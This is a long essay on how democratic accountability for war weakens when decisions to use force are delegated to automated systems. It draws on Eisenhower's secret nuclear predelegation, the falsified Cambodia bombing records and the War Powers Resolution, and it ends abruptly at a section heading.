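# Democratic accountability when war decisions are delegated to automated systems

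## Who answers for a decision to use force

Democratic accountability for war is the principle that people who commit a country to fighting must answer for it to the legislature, the courts and the voters. It assumes that a person made the choice and had reasons for it, which is harder to assume when automated systems are involved. Warships carry guns that pick out incoming missiles and fire at them without an order, software sifts the intelligence leaders rely on, and some lawyers expect cyber defences that strike back faster than a human could read the alert.

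In *Computer says, "war"* (2026), the political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller expect artificial intelligence to play a growing part in governments' decisions about whether and when to fight. They acknowledge that this forecast is speculative, but there is some evidence for it. The consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested machine learning as a way to predict enemy attacks, as have Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces.

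### What it means to answer

Politicians use the word "accountability" for nearly anything praiseworthy. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. He defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor "may face consequences". The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

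A defence ministry that posts its strike figures online is transparent, but under this definition it is accountable only if somebody can question the figures and the ministry can face consequences for its answers. The consequences need not be formal penalties or come from whoever asked the questions. For example, an audit office may expose a failure, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction is enough.

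Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which comes after the fact, from the wider idea of control, which includes orders and permissions given beforehand. A legislature exercises control when it votes on a war in advance, and holds the defence minister to account when it summons the minister afterwards. Accountability can still restrain decisions before they are made, because officials who expect hard questions tend to adjust what they do. A missile-defence computer can't anticipate such questions, so any restraint of that kind has to come from the people who build it, set its limits and switch it on.

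In a parliamentary democracy, power passes from voters to representatives, then to ministers and their officials, and the duty to answer runs back the other way. (American voters choose the president separately, so a president answers to them as well as to Congress.) Applied to war, this gives five questions, one for each link in what can be called the accountability chain:

1. Who had the authority to use force, and from what law or order?
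2. Who decided? An overseer needs an identifiable person to question.
3. Who was told, and when? Committees cannot ask about operations they have never heard of.
4. Can an outsider reconstruct the reasons from records or testimony?
5. Can anyone impose a consequence, from a lost vote to a prosecution?

The question about authority comes from the chain of delegation. The other four break Bovens's definition into parts that an outsider can check. "Who decided?" was hard to answer long before computers. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials work on a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, and the people who had the idea have often left by the time it goes wrong. The usual political solution is to hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below. Armed forces apply this rule strictly. In the US Navy, a captain loses command after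 a negligent collision, even if the captain was asleep at the time.

### Starting a war and choosing a target

Resort-to-force decisions, which start or widen hostilities, differ from targeting decisions, which pick a particular person or object to strike within a military operation. The United Nations Charter restricts when a state may resort to force, while international humanitarian law regulates how it fights. The two kinds of decision also tend to have different overseers. Commanders and military lawyers deal with targeting, sometimes many times a day. The choice to go to war comes up rarely, at the top of government, and legislatures claim a share in it.

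Erskine and Miller argue that scholars and diplomats have neglected AI "in the war-room" and looked mostly at targeting, including autonomous weapons and the software Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza.

An automated system's response to a local incident can also start a war. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, discusses a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on a snowy border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips, his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot reacts immediately. The robot is responding to gunfire, but it may also have begun a war between Russia and NATO, of which Estonia is a member.

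### Who holds the power in the United States

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article II makes the president commander in chief. *The Declare War Clause, Part 2*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes the interpretation of the Article I clause as complex and still evolving. The split goes back to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where a draft would have let Congress "make" war. On 17 August James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to change "make" to "declare". Madison's notes, reproduced in the National Park Service's *War Powers of Congress*, give the purpose as "leaving to the Executive the power to repel sudden attacks".

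*The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records Pierce Butler's argument for giving the president the whole power to make war, because he thought no president would do so without the nation's support. Roger Sherman preferred the original word, "make", because "declare" narrowed Congress's role too far. But he wanted an executive "able to repel and not to commence war". "Declare" could be read to mean that Congress merely gives formal recognition to a war that already exists. Given the debate, the commentary in Justia's *Declaration of War* considers it more likely that the delegates meant only to let a president meet a sudden attack without waiting for Congress.

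Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, as Defense One (2026) summarises it, a president may send forces into hostilities after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in a national emergency that follows an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. In other cases, a 60-day time limit begins.

Presidents of both parties have claimed much more than this. Their lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel apply a two-part test, which speakers at a Brookings event describe in *Using military force in Iran*. The operation must serve a sufficiently important national interest, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. An operation can pass this test even if no one has attacked the United States.

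Presidents rarely face consequences for deciding to use force, even when responsibility is clear. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith writes that courts have never set limits in this field, and that Congress and the public have only occasionally constrained a president, usually after a disaster. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 illustrates this, since everybody knew who had decided to attack. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, judged that the attack strained even the executive branch's broad view of its own powers. When the 60-day deadline arrived, President Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated", noting that the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April, as CBS News reported in *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*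 (2026). American strikes later resumed, and critics writing in Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* concluded that the administration was treating them as a new war with a new 60-day deadline.

### Three ways to hand the decision over

The sudden-attack exception and the argument for automation both rest on the need for speed. A president who is allowed to act alone because Congress is too slow may come to think that a president is also too slow, particularly against hypersonic missiles or malware, and that someone or something else has to act.

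When presidents delegate decisions to use force, they have traditionally delegated them to subordinates. In the UVA Law interview *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Ashley Deeks recalls that President Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons. More recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. A subordinate is an identifiable person who can refuse and can testify. Deeks still warns that such arrangements can dilute civilian command, that the officer may not do what the president would have wanted, and that the public may not learn who made the choice.

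When a system is allowed to act on its own, it can fire without a human decision. The American Security Project explains that the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range, has an autonomous mode in which it selects targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires by itself, though a person may step in to stop it. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) observed that the automated responses then in use were mostly of this fixed, defensive kind, and warned that machine learning could produce systems able to launch counter-attacks. Lawyers still dispute how much of the decision to use force a leader may delegate to a machine.

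When a system only recommends, nobody has formally delegated the decision. The software estimates the probability of an attack or ranks possible responses, and an official approves or declines. The worry is automation bias. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a report from a project funded by the Australian government, Erskine (2025) describes this as a tendency to accept a computer's output without question, which also leaves officials less practised in their own judgement. If the bias is strong enough, the official is only formally approving the software's conclusion.

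Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, thinks this worry excuses people too easily. In his view, a commander who trusts an algorithm without probing it does the same thing as one who orders fire on an unverified report, and remains responsible after delegating the execution of the task. This seems right as a statement of who ought to be responsible. But Bovens's definition also requires a forum that can get answers and act on them. The sleeping captain faces such a forum, because the Navy can investigate the collision and take away the ship. A president who starts a war faces a Congress that seldom does anything comparable.

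### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks, who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, describes two obstacles to accountability when secret institutions use opaque software. The outer box is national security secrecy. Officials classify the decisions, the congressional committees that oversee them have small staffs and limited expertise, and judges mostly defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell why it produced a given recommendation.

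Secrecy and opaque models keep different people from understanding a decision to use force. Secrecy hides the decision from the public, but a senator with the right clearance can learn about it, and declassification eventually reveals some of it to everyone. Clearance does not help with an opaque model. The official who relied on the model may be no better able to explain its output than the senator who asks.

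In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Faiza Patel (2025) notes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, or whether analysts used AI to write a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel adds that existing reporting laws were written for discrete actions, whereas an AI system that supports military command may run around the clock.

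Some systems are more opaque than others. Filler points out that fear and bad memory make human judgement under fire opaque too, and that a machine can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. Deeks, Lubell and Murray similarly allow that a state might justify a use of force better than states do now if it could program its algorithms to produce explanations. A good log may be all an investigator needs for software that follows written rules, but for a model that learned its behaviour from data, the log may show the inputs and the resulting score without showing how they are connected. Erskine and Miller warn that a state might go to war and be unable to explain why. They note that an official inquiry examined the British government's reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. Such inquiries rely heavily on officials' minutes and memos, and a model may leave no equivalent record.

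### When the defence fires back

In her interview, Deeks imagines a state that lets its cyber systems respond on their own to certain attacks on military bases, setting off implants already in the attacker's networks and causing physical damage. Her scenario becomes a useful test case with some invented details. One night, intruders begin shutting down the computers at an air base. The defensive software attributes the intrusion to a neighbouring state and triggers an implant in a power station there, starting a fire less than a minute after the intrusion began. The fire kills a dozen workers. The neighbour, which blames criminals for the original intrusion, launches missiles at the base, and by morning the two countries are at war.

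The government can cite a written, if contestable, source of authority for the system's response. The president signed an order a year earlier that allowed the system to respond, and relies on the power to "repel sudden attacks," in Madison's phrase. Critics will reply that wrecking a foreign power station goes well beyond repelling an attack, and that Madison's phrase does not address permission granted a year ahead.

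When an automated system launches a strike, accountability breaks down over the question of who decided. The president approved a policy, engineers chose the threshold at which the software would treat an intrusion as an attack, a contractor supplied the data, and an officer switched the system on, but none of them chose to strike that country on that night. Political custom would hold the president answerable for everything subordinates did. That identifies someone to hold responsible, but the president can explain only why the system seemed a good idea a year earlier. No witness can explain why the country went to war that night.

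When a president secretly authorizes software to use force and it fires a year later, Congress, investigators and voters may struggle to hold the president accountable. The War Powers Resolution requires a report to Congress within 48 hours, but lawmakers' questions might have changed the outcome only before the attack, when the order was secret. Investigators find a log, which may not explain why the software identified a neighbouring country as the attacker. Congress could cut off funds, but only if it is willing to do so while missiles are landing. Voters can punish the president for trusting the system only if they learn that it fired first.

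Now suppose the software had only made a recommendation. It wakes the president with an estimate of 94 per cent that the neighbour is behind the intrusion and about to do worse, and the president approves the counter-attack. Voters again know who made the decision and whom to blame, but the reasons for it are now missing. The president can truthfully tell a committee that the estimate was 94 per cent, and perhaps nobody in the room can explain how the software arrived at that figure.

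## Advance authority for commanders to use nuclear weapons, 1950s to 1970s

In the late 1950s, US President Dwight Eisenhower secretly wrote down the conditions under which a handful of generals and admirals could use nuclear weapons without asking him. Specialists call this predelegation, meaning authority given in advance to use a weapon without a new order if stated conditions arise. Documentary proof became public about forty years later, when the National Security Archive, an independent research institute in Washington that seeks access to secret government records, published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

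For centuries, naval commanders sailed with advance orders for what to do once nobody at home could reach them, as Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. But President Truman had made nuclear weapons an exception. Nuclear specialist William Burr (2025) recounts that the civilian deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki shocked Truman into forbidding further atomic bombing without his express authority. In 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

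### From one sentence to 23 pages

Eisenhower loosened that rule to save time. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send a president's orders to its forces (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). At a council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his colleagues whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers closing in wouldn't use "every weapon at hand."

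On 15 March 1956 President Eisenhower approved a general policy paper, NSC 5602/1, after adding a sentence to its paragraph on nuclear weapons. Under that sentence, as reproduced in the online document collection The President and the Bomb, any authorisation "given in advance will be determined by the President". This established that a president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance, but did not itself give anyone permission to fire. Five weeks later Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States.

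Officials then worked on a much wider authorisation. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 version that covered major attacks almost anywhere. Commanders could use only the size and number of weapons they needed, and had to report to the president immediately afterwards. Eisenhower approved guidelines that May, and the authorisation of 22 May 1957 became the basis for detailed instructions, which took another two years.

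Eisenhower closely supervised the drafting of the instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) quotes his objection in June 1958 that giving the decision to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". That December he worried that senior commanders would pass the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, and wanted nobody to do so without his specific approval. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, then the deputy secretary of defence, that the wording must not risk "giving license" to commanders. He asked Gates to meet them and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. The surviving copy carries revisions dated from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960.

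Eisenhower told the June 1958 meeting that only six or seven top commanders would see the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected them to leak to allied governments anyway, and feared that allies would then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Secrecy therefore kept the plan not only from Moscow but also from friendly governments that might have objected to a nuclear war on their own soil.

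### The conditions

The instructions covered the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others. Feaver and Geers put the total at up to seven officers of three- and four-star rank. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the limits on them. Combined with the earlier texts, his summary gives a rule with three main branches:

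| Situation | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching US territory, or submarines are about to fire missiles at it | Senior commanders, including those in air defence | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or at sea, without consulting the president |
| Soviet or Chinese forces make a major attack on major US forces abroad | The US commander responsible for those forces | Use nuclear weapons on the attacking forces, but not on Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |
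| The United States suffers a nuclear attack | The secretary of defence or a top commander | Retaliate against the enemy identified as responsible |

Commanders could use this authority only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision, or no way to get one. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that an attack on forces abroad qualified only if the attackers showed "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", which excluded minor clashes. Except when shooting at bombers or submarines on their way to attack, a commander also had to "make every effort" to consult the president, so far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command" (wording from Bundy's period, quoted by the National Security Archive).

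The authority was also effective "only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or a successor, according to the order that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services, sent to Strategic Air Command (SAC). The State Department printed the order as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Each commander had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

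The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to use all available means to find out whether an attack had happened, but allowed him to assume that it had once he established that communications with Washington were impossible. Censors removed many of the surrounding lines, so the full procedure remains unknown, but a headquarters cut off from Washington could have mistaken an undersea cable fault for the destruction of the capital.

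Some of the triggers did not require the enemy to use nuclear weapons first. Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have started using nuclear weapons on his own authority. Eisenhower had reservations about this, though it matched NATO planning at the time, which assumed early use of nuclear weapons in any large European battle. In such a case, predelegation covered more than the choice of targets, because a general could have turned a conventional war into a nuclear one, which is a resort-to-force decision.

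### Kennedy, Johnson and a question in an election

John Kennedy learned about the instructions before he took office, when a White House aide showed him a booklet that included them. On 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, Bundy, who also advised Kennedy, warned him in writing that a subordinate who met a large Russian attack and failed to reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis.

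Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to dislike Eisenhower's advance instructions to commanders. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide on a reply. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version. Johnson did so on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

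According to notes from Johnson's briefing that month, the vice-president would take charge if Johnson disappeared, and if there was no vice-president "then the power is in McNamara's hands". There was no vice-president in 1964, and Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. The officials in the room were thus planning to bypass an elected leader of Congress in favour of a cabinet appointee, and Congress had no occasion to object.

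Six months later the subject became an election issue. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, proposed giving local commanders authority over small nuclear weapons. Johnson replied that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility" for such a decision. McNamara told the press that the person who decides "is and must continue to be the President". Voters took Johnson to be denying that any such delegation existed, though his sentence can be read as true, since a president who delegates a decision remains responsible for it. Bundy also took it as a denial, and on 22 September he advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

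The last change in the documents came in October 1968, three months before Johnson left office. Until then, under standing orders code-named Furtherance, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was to blame. These orders are hard to reconcile with the limits in Bundy's summary four years earlier, and Burr could not establish which war plan had required a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended a change. "This was dangerous," his security adviser Walt Rostow told him. The revised orders let commanders choose a limited response against the country responsible and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

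### What Congress could find out

Hints of this advance authority had been in print for years. In 1958 General Earle Partridge, then head of North American air defence, told the *New York Times* that his command could fire a nuclear weapon in combat without the president's specific approval. Thomas Power, as head of Strategic Air Command, told Congress that he held "conditional authority", but legislators had no way to learn what the conditions were.

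In 1975 Clement Zablocki, who chaired the House subcommittee on international security, asked the Congressional Research Service who could order the use of nuclear weapons. The debate then was about first use. The Federation of American Scientists' *First Use Deserves More Than One Decision Maker* (1975), for instance, called for an investigation of the political controls. The Service's reply, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), found that a president could delegate the decision almost without limit. Its author could not determine whether any president had done so. When he asked the Pentagon, it replied that "Only the President can authorize the use of our nuclear weapons" and that the details were highly classified.

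The Pentagon's reply to Zablocki was misleading at best. Knight-Boyle, drawing on work by Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais, writes that from the 1960s until 1992 the head of North American air defence had authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. Zablocki had asked about exactly this kind of permission, even if a president who authorises something years ahead has arguably still authorised it.

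The subcommittee held its hearings in March 1976 and published them as the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons preserving responsible control* (1976). According to Wikipedia's article *Pre-delegation authority*, which cites two pages of the record, retired vice-admiral Gerald Miller told members about the air defence delegation and attributed it to the poor warning systems of earlier years. The article says he could not confirm that Eisenhower had delegated his authority more widely, and seriously doubted it. If that summary is accurate, a public hearing held specifically to examine control of nuclear weapons heard about the air defence delegation but got no confirmation of the wider one, which involved larger weapons.

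Congress then let the matter drop. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said in November 2017 that neither his committee nor its House counterpart had met on the topic for 41 years. In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, the law professor Dakota Rudesill notes that the scenarios witnesses discussed in 2017 had all come up in 1976, including one in which a president orders a strike with no threat in sight.

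Historians made more progress than legislators in uncovering the instructions. Burr identifies a spring 1983 article by David Rosenberg in the journal *International Security* as perhaps the earliest published reference to them. Requests for the documents began in 1989, and the National Security Archive made its own in 1993. Agencies first released heavily censored pages, which the Archive published in March 1998. It then appealed to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which can overrule an agency's refusal to declassify. That summer the Archive published the complete text of the 1957 authorisation, and in April 2001 the panel released most of the instructions. In one round, the panel overruled the agencies on 81 of 96 documents.

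The Defense Department withheld some passages of the instructions, apparently because they bore on war plans still in force in 2001. Getting the record of Johnson's 1968 decision released took nine years, from 2003 to 2012. Feaver and Geers report a 1976 plan to revoke some or all of the arrangements, but it is not publicly known whether any survive.

### Was the secret worth its cost?

The best argument for Eisenhower's instructions is that an enemy would have had a reason to attack Washington by surprise if one strike could have left the whole arsenal without anyone to command it. The legal line of succession would not have solved this problem in a war that might last hours. It runs from the vice-president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a few of those people would have known how to manage a nuclear war. An officer who already had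 orders could act at once and lawfully, and a president who regained contact could take back control of the decision.

Deterrence is a weaker defence, because a threat cannot deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, thought the secrecy paradoxical for this reason. But Feaver and Geers observe that publishing too much would help an enemy get round the system, and Partridge had in any case told the newspapers something. These are reasons not to publish the text, but they do little to explain why nobody briefed Zablocki's subcommittee in private.

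Eisenhower also relied on the character of his officers and, in Burr's account, was confident that they would not overstep. Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, gave reason to doubt this. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, which none of Eisenhower's conditions covered. The system had no mechanical safeguard against a commander like him, because an officer who might have to act without Washington needed everything required to give a valid launch order. As Feaver and Geers put it, such an officer had to be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Predelegation favoured the "always" side of what Feaver (2017), in testimony to the Senate, described as a long debate in nuclear command between "always" and "never": weapons that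 always work on a proper order, and never fire without one.

General Robert Kehler, who later commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits" of advance authority. By then it was less necessary, because radar and communications had improved and planners had other answers to a surprise attack, including launch on warning. In 1957, with a slow telephone link and almost no warning, there was a strong case for some advance authority but a much weaker one for hiding it from every elected official outside the White House. That secrecy, rather than the advance authority itself, damaged accountability.

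The commanders' authority was properly granted, or nearly so. The president had reviewed the rule's language himself and approved it in writing. A statute requires presidents to publish delegations in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and no president published these. But the Congressional Research Service thought that the president, as commander in chief, probably did not have to.

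Overseers could also have identified who decided, because only the holders of a few posts had the power, but this link was weaker in practice. According to Wikipedia's summary of Ellsberg's account, communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day, and the commander there, Admiral Harry Felt, passed his own authority down to the next level. If so, the power reached well below the rank at which Eisenhower had tried to stop it, and half of the condition for using it, silence from Washington, was met daily.

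The reasons for the policy also survived, in letters, minutes and successive drafts detailed enough for a historian to follow Eisenhower's thinking meeting by meeting, but they became public forty years late. Overseers were not told about the policy, so officials faced no consequences for it. No committee could question a policy that the Pentagon would not confirm, and voters in the 1964 presidential election held a false belief about what Johnson had already approved. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were all dead by the time the first records were released.

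### An instruction to a person and an instruction to a machine

Eisenhower's instructions have the same form as the president's order to the cyber defences in the air-base scenario. In both cases, the president sets conditions for an event that nobody can foresee and that will happen in the president's absence.

Mistakes in rules written in advance remain until someone reviews the rules. Under the Furtherance orders, the United States would have fired missiles at China in response to Soviet actions. The mistake was easy to spot, and none of Johnson's advisers defended it once they discussed it. But the orders had been in force since at least 1964, and few people had been allowed to read them. Secrecy would likewise limit the number of people who could find errors in an automated system's code.

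The instructions permitted officers to fire but did not require them to, and every important term required judgment. Officers had to decide whether an attack was "major", whether the enemy's intention was "evident", and whether the situation was one of "grave necessity". They also had to work out which country was responsible, and whether war or weather had cut the line to Washington. A general who doubted his radar could wait another ten minutes. Even under the near-automatic Furtherance orders, a person had to give the command.

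Software can apply a word like "major" only after someone defines it as a number. An engineer must choose how many aircraft make a major attack, or how many minutes of silence mean that the president is gone. An advantage is that a committee can read those numbers and investigators can run the program against thousands of imaginary attacks, which nobody could do with a commander like Curtis LeMay. McNamara feared that a human commander would misread an accident, so that risk applies to people as much as to machines. But testing covers only the cases that the testers think of, and a contractor whom no president has briefed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions may choose the threshold.

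Eisenhower's system left the decision to use nuclear weapons without a presidential order to about seven officers. Johnson told voters in 1964 that two or more people had to decide independently that an order was genuine before a weapon could be used, but those people did not assess the reasons for the order. A crew that received a valid command from a predelegated general had no way to check whether Washington had gone silent. A passage of recent US law, reprinted by CustomsMobile, refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and a crew turning keys would meet that description without judging whether the weapons should be used.

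Commanders could still correct a mistaken decision to send bombers, but not one to launch ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled. The Atlantic commander's orders required him to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. If the president regained contact an hour after take-off, he could still stop the attack.

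## Reporting laws for war and covert action, 1969 to 1991

No American commander ever used the nuclear authority that Eisenhower secretly delegated. President Richard Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice-president, kept the facts of a bombing campaign from the public for more than four years. When they came out in the summer of 1973, Congress was already working on a law requiring presidents to report their wars. In 1974 it passed another law, on secret operations abroad. These laws or their successors still determine when Congress learns about a use of force.

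### Two sets of records for Cambodia

In 1969 North Vietnamese troops were fighting in South Vietnam from bases just over the border in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, wanted to bomb the bases, and Nixon agreed after rockets hit Saigon. The first B-52s struck on 18 March. Over fourteen months they flew 3,875 sorties and dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs, according to the official Air Force history *Air War over South Vietnam*.

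Before each raid, Abrams sent two requests. One went through ordinary channels and proposed a target in South Vietnam, close to the border. The other went over a special link and gave the real target in Cambodia, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, approved. Planners on Guam labelled the raid with the name and time of the South Vietnamese target. They briefed the crews on that target, and only the pilot and navigator of each plane knew they would bomb a different one.

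The planes dropped their bombs on a signal from ground radar. At one radar station, a courier brought Major Hal Knight the true coordinates in a plain envelope on the afternoon before a raid. Afterwards Knight burned every paper that showed them and entered the cover target in the report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). The routine reports gave the right figures for fuel, flying hours and bombs because supply officers needed them to order replacements. The real results went by secure message to the few people allowed to see them.

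The deception held up because much of the falsified record was accurate. Anyone who checked the bombs dropped against the flights made would have found nothing wrong, although about one in five of the B-52 sorties listed for South Vietnam had hit Cambodia. A clerk adding up the ordinary files would have unknowingly passed on false totals. In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia, and the reply left out every B-52 raid before May 1970. Officials later blamed the false data on the high classification of the true figures, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Report on Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon*.

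Nixon had a diplomatic reason for the secrecy. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, had hinted that he would tolerate strikes on the bases if nobody announced them, and a public admission might have forced him to protest. The Air Force history credits the silence with helping to restore relations between the two countries. The diplomatic reason may explain why Nixon made no announcement in 1969, but it does not explain the Pentagon's answer to the Senate in 1973, three years after Sihanouk's overthrow. The North Vietnamese, who were the target, had known about the raids since the first night.

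In December 1972 Knight, who had left the Air Force, wrote to a senator, and his letter reached Harold Hughes, an Iowa Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. In July 1973 Hughes asked General George Brown, who had commanded the air force in Vietnam, whether there had been strikes in Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked for a closed session and confirmed the strikes. Within days Knight testified and the Pentagon admitted the raids. Congress had voted on 1 July to end all bombing in Cambodia by 15 August, before the government had acknowledged the early raids.

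Nobody admitted to ordering the false records. Laird said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called the falsification deplorable and said the White House had not known of it. General Earle Wheeler, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs, said the military devised the dual system after Nixon demanded the tightest security. He denied any "intent to deceive", arguing that the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. This is another example of Bovens's problem of many hands, but investigators could still question each person involved.

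On 30 July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against an article of impeachment that charged Nixon with concealing the bombing from Congress. Some opponents argued that Nixon had given Congress enough notice by informing key members. Five senators and representatives had known by the summer of 1969, and Laird told a few more. Supporters of the article replied that a handful of members could not stand in for Congress, particularly while the president was telling the public something else. One opponent said he voted no partly because the committee could not publicly use documents tying the president to the concealment, which the president had refused to declassify.

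### What the War Powers Resolution requires

On 7 November 1973 Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* over Nixon's veto. Its declared purpose was to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president applied to any entry into hostilities. It sets out four steps.

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending armed forces into hostilities or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. The law does not specify whom to consult or how, and it sets no penalty for failing to do so. In practice, the president decides when consultation is possible. Still, consultation is the only one of the four steps that comes before the fighting starts.

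Within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities without a declaration of war, the president must report in writing to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The report must explain the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration of the fighting. The president must also report sending troops equipped for combat into a foreign country or substantially increasing the number already there, but only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the time limit. Presidents have usually avoided specifying which kind of report they were making. They write instead that the report is "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, which avoids conceding that the law binds them or that the time limit has started.

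The president must withdraw the forces within sixty days of the report, or of the day it was due if that came first, so a president cannot delay the deadline by failing to report. The forces may stay longer if Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the period, or become physically unable to meet because of an attack on the country. The president may also take up to thirty more days to bring the troops out if their safety requires it. Importantly, the war is supposed to end if Congress does nothing.

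The War Powers Resolution states that nothing in it gives the president any new authority, so it is hard to read the sixty days as permission for any war a president chooses, as some readers do. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* describes the period mainly as time for Congress to decide whether to authorise fighting that it has not yet approved. Congress left "hostilities" undefined, which let the Obama administration argue in 2011 that its air campaign over Libya did not qualify.

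The last step lets Congress end the fighting at any time by passing a concurrent resolution that directs the president to remove the forces. Both houses must pass the resolution, but it does not go to the president for signature. To prevent leaders from stalling the proposal, the law gives each house in turn fifteen days in committee and three more days to vote. Unless a house votes to change the schedule, the process takes at most 36 days, plus up to six more for a committee to settle any difference between the two versions.

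The War Powers Resolution suits a war that lasts for months, but most uses of force since 1973 have been much shorter. Using a collection of the reports at New York University, Just Security counted nearly forty cases of actual or imminent hostilities that presidents described as responses to threats, protection of Americans or rescues. Thirty of them ended within a day or two, before the report was due. In such cases Congress receives an account of an operation that is already over. The reports still have some value, since most presidents have filed them most of the time. But after the first report, a president need not send another for as long as six months.

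In the air-base scenario, the president's only chance to consult Congress came when signing the order, a year before the system fired. The Resolution did not require consultation then, because no hostilities were under way or imminent. The Resolution also refers to introducing "United States Armed Forces", and government lawyers could argue that code in a foreign power station is not an armed force.

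### Chadha and the vote without force

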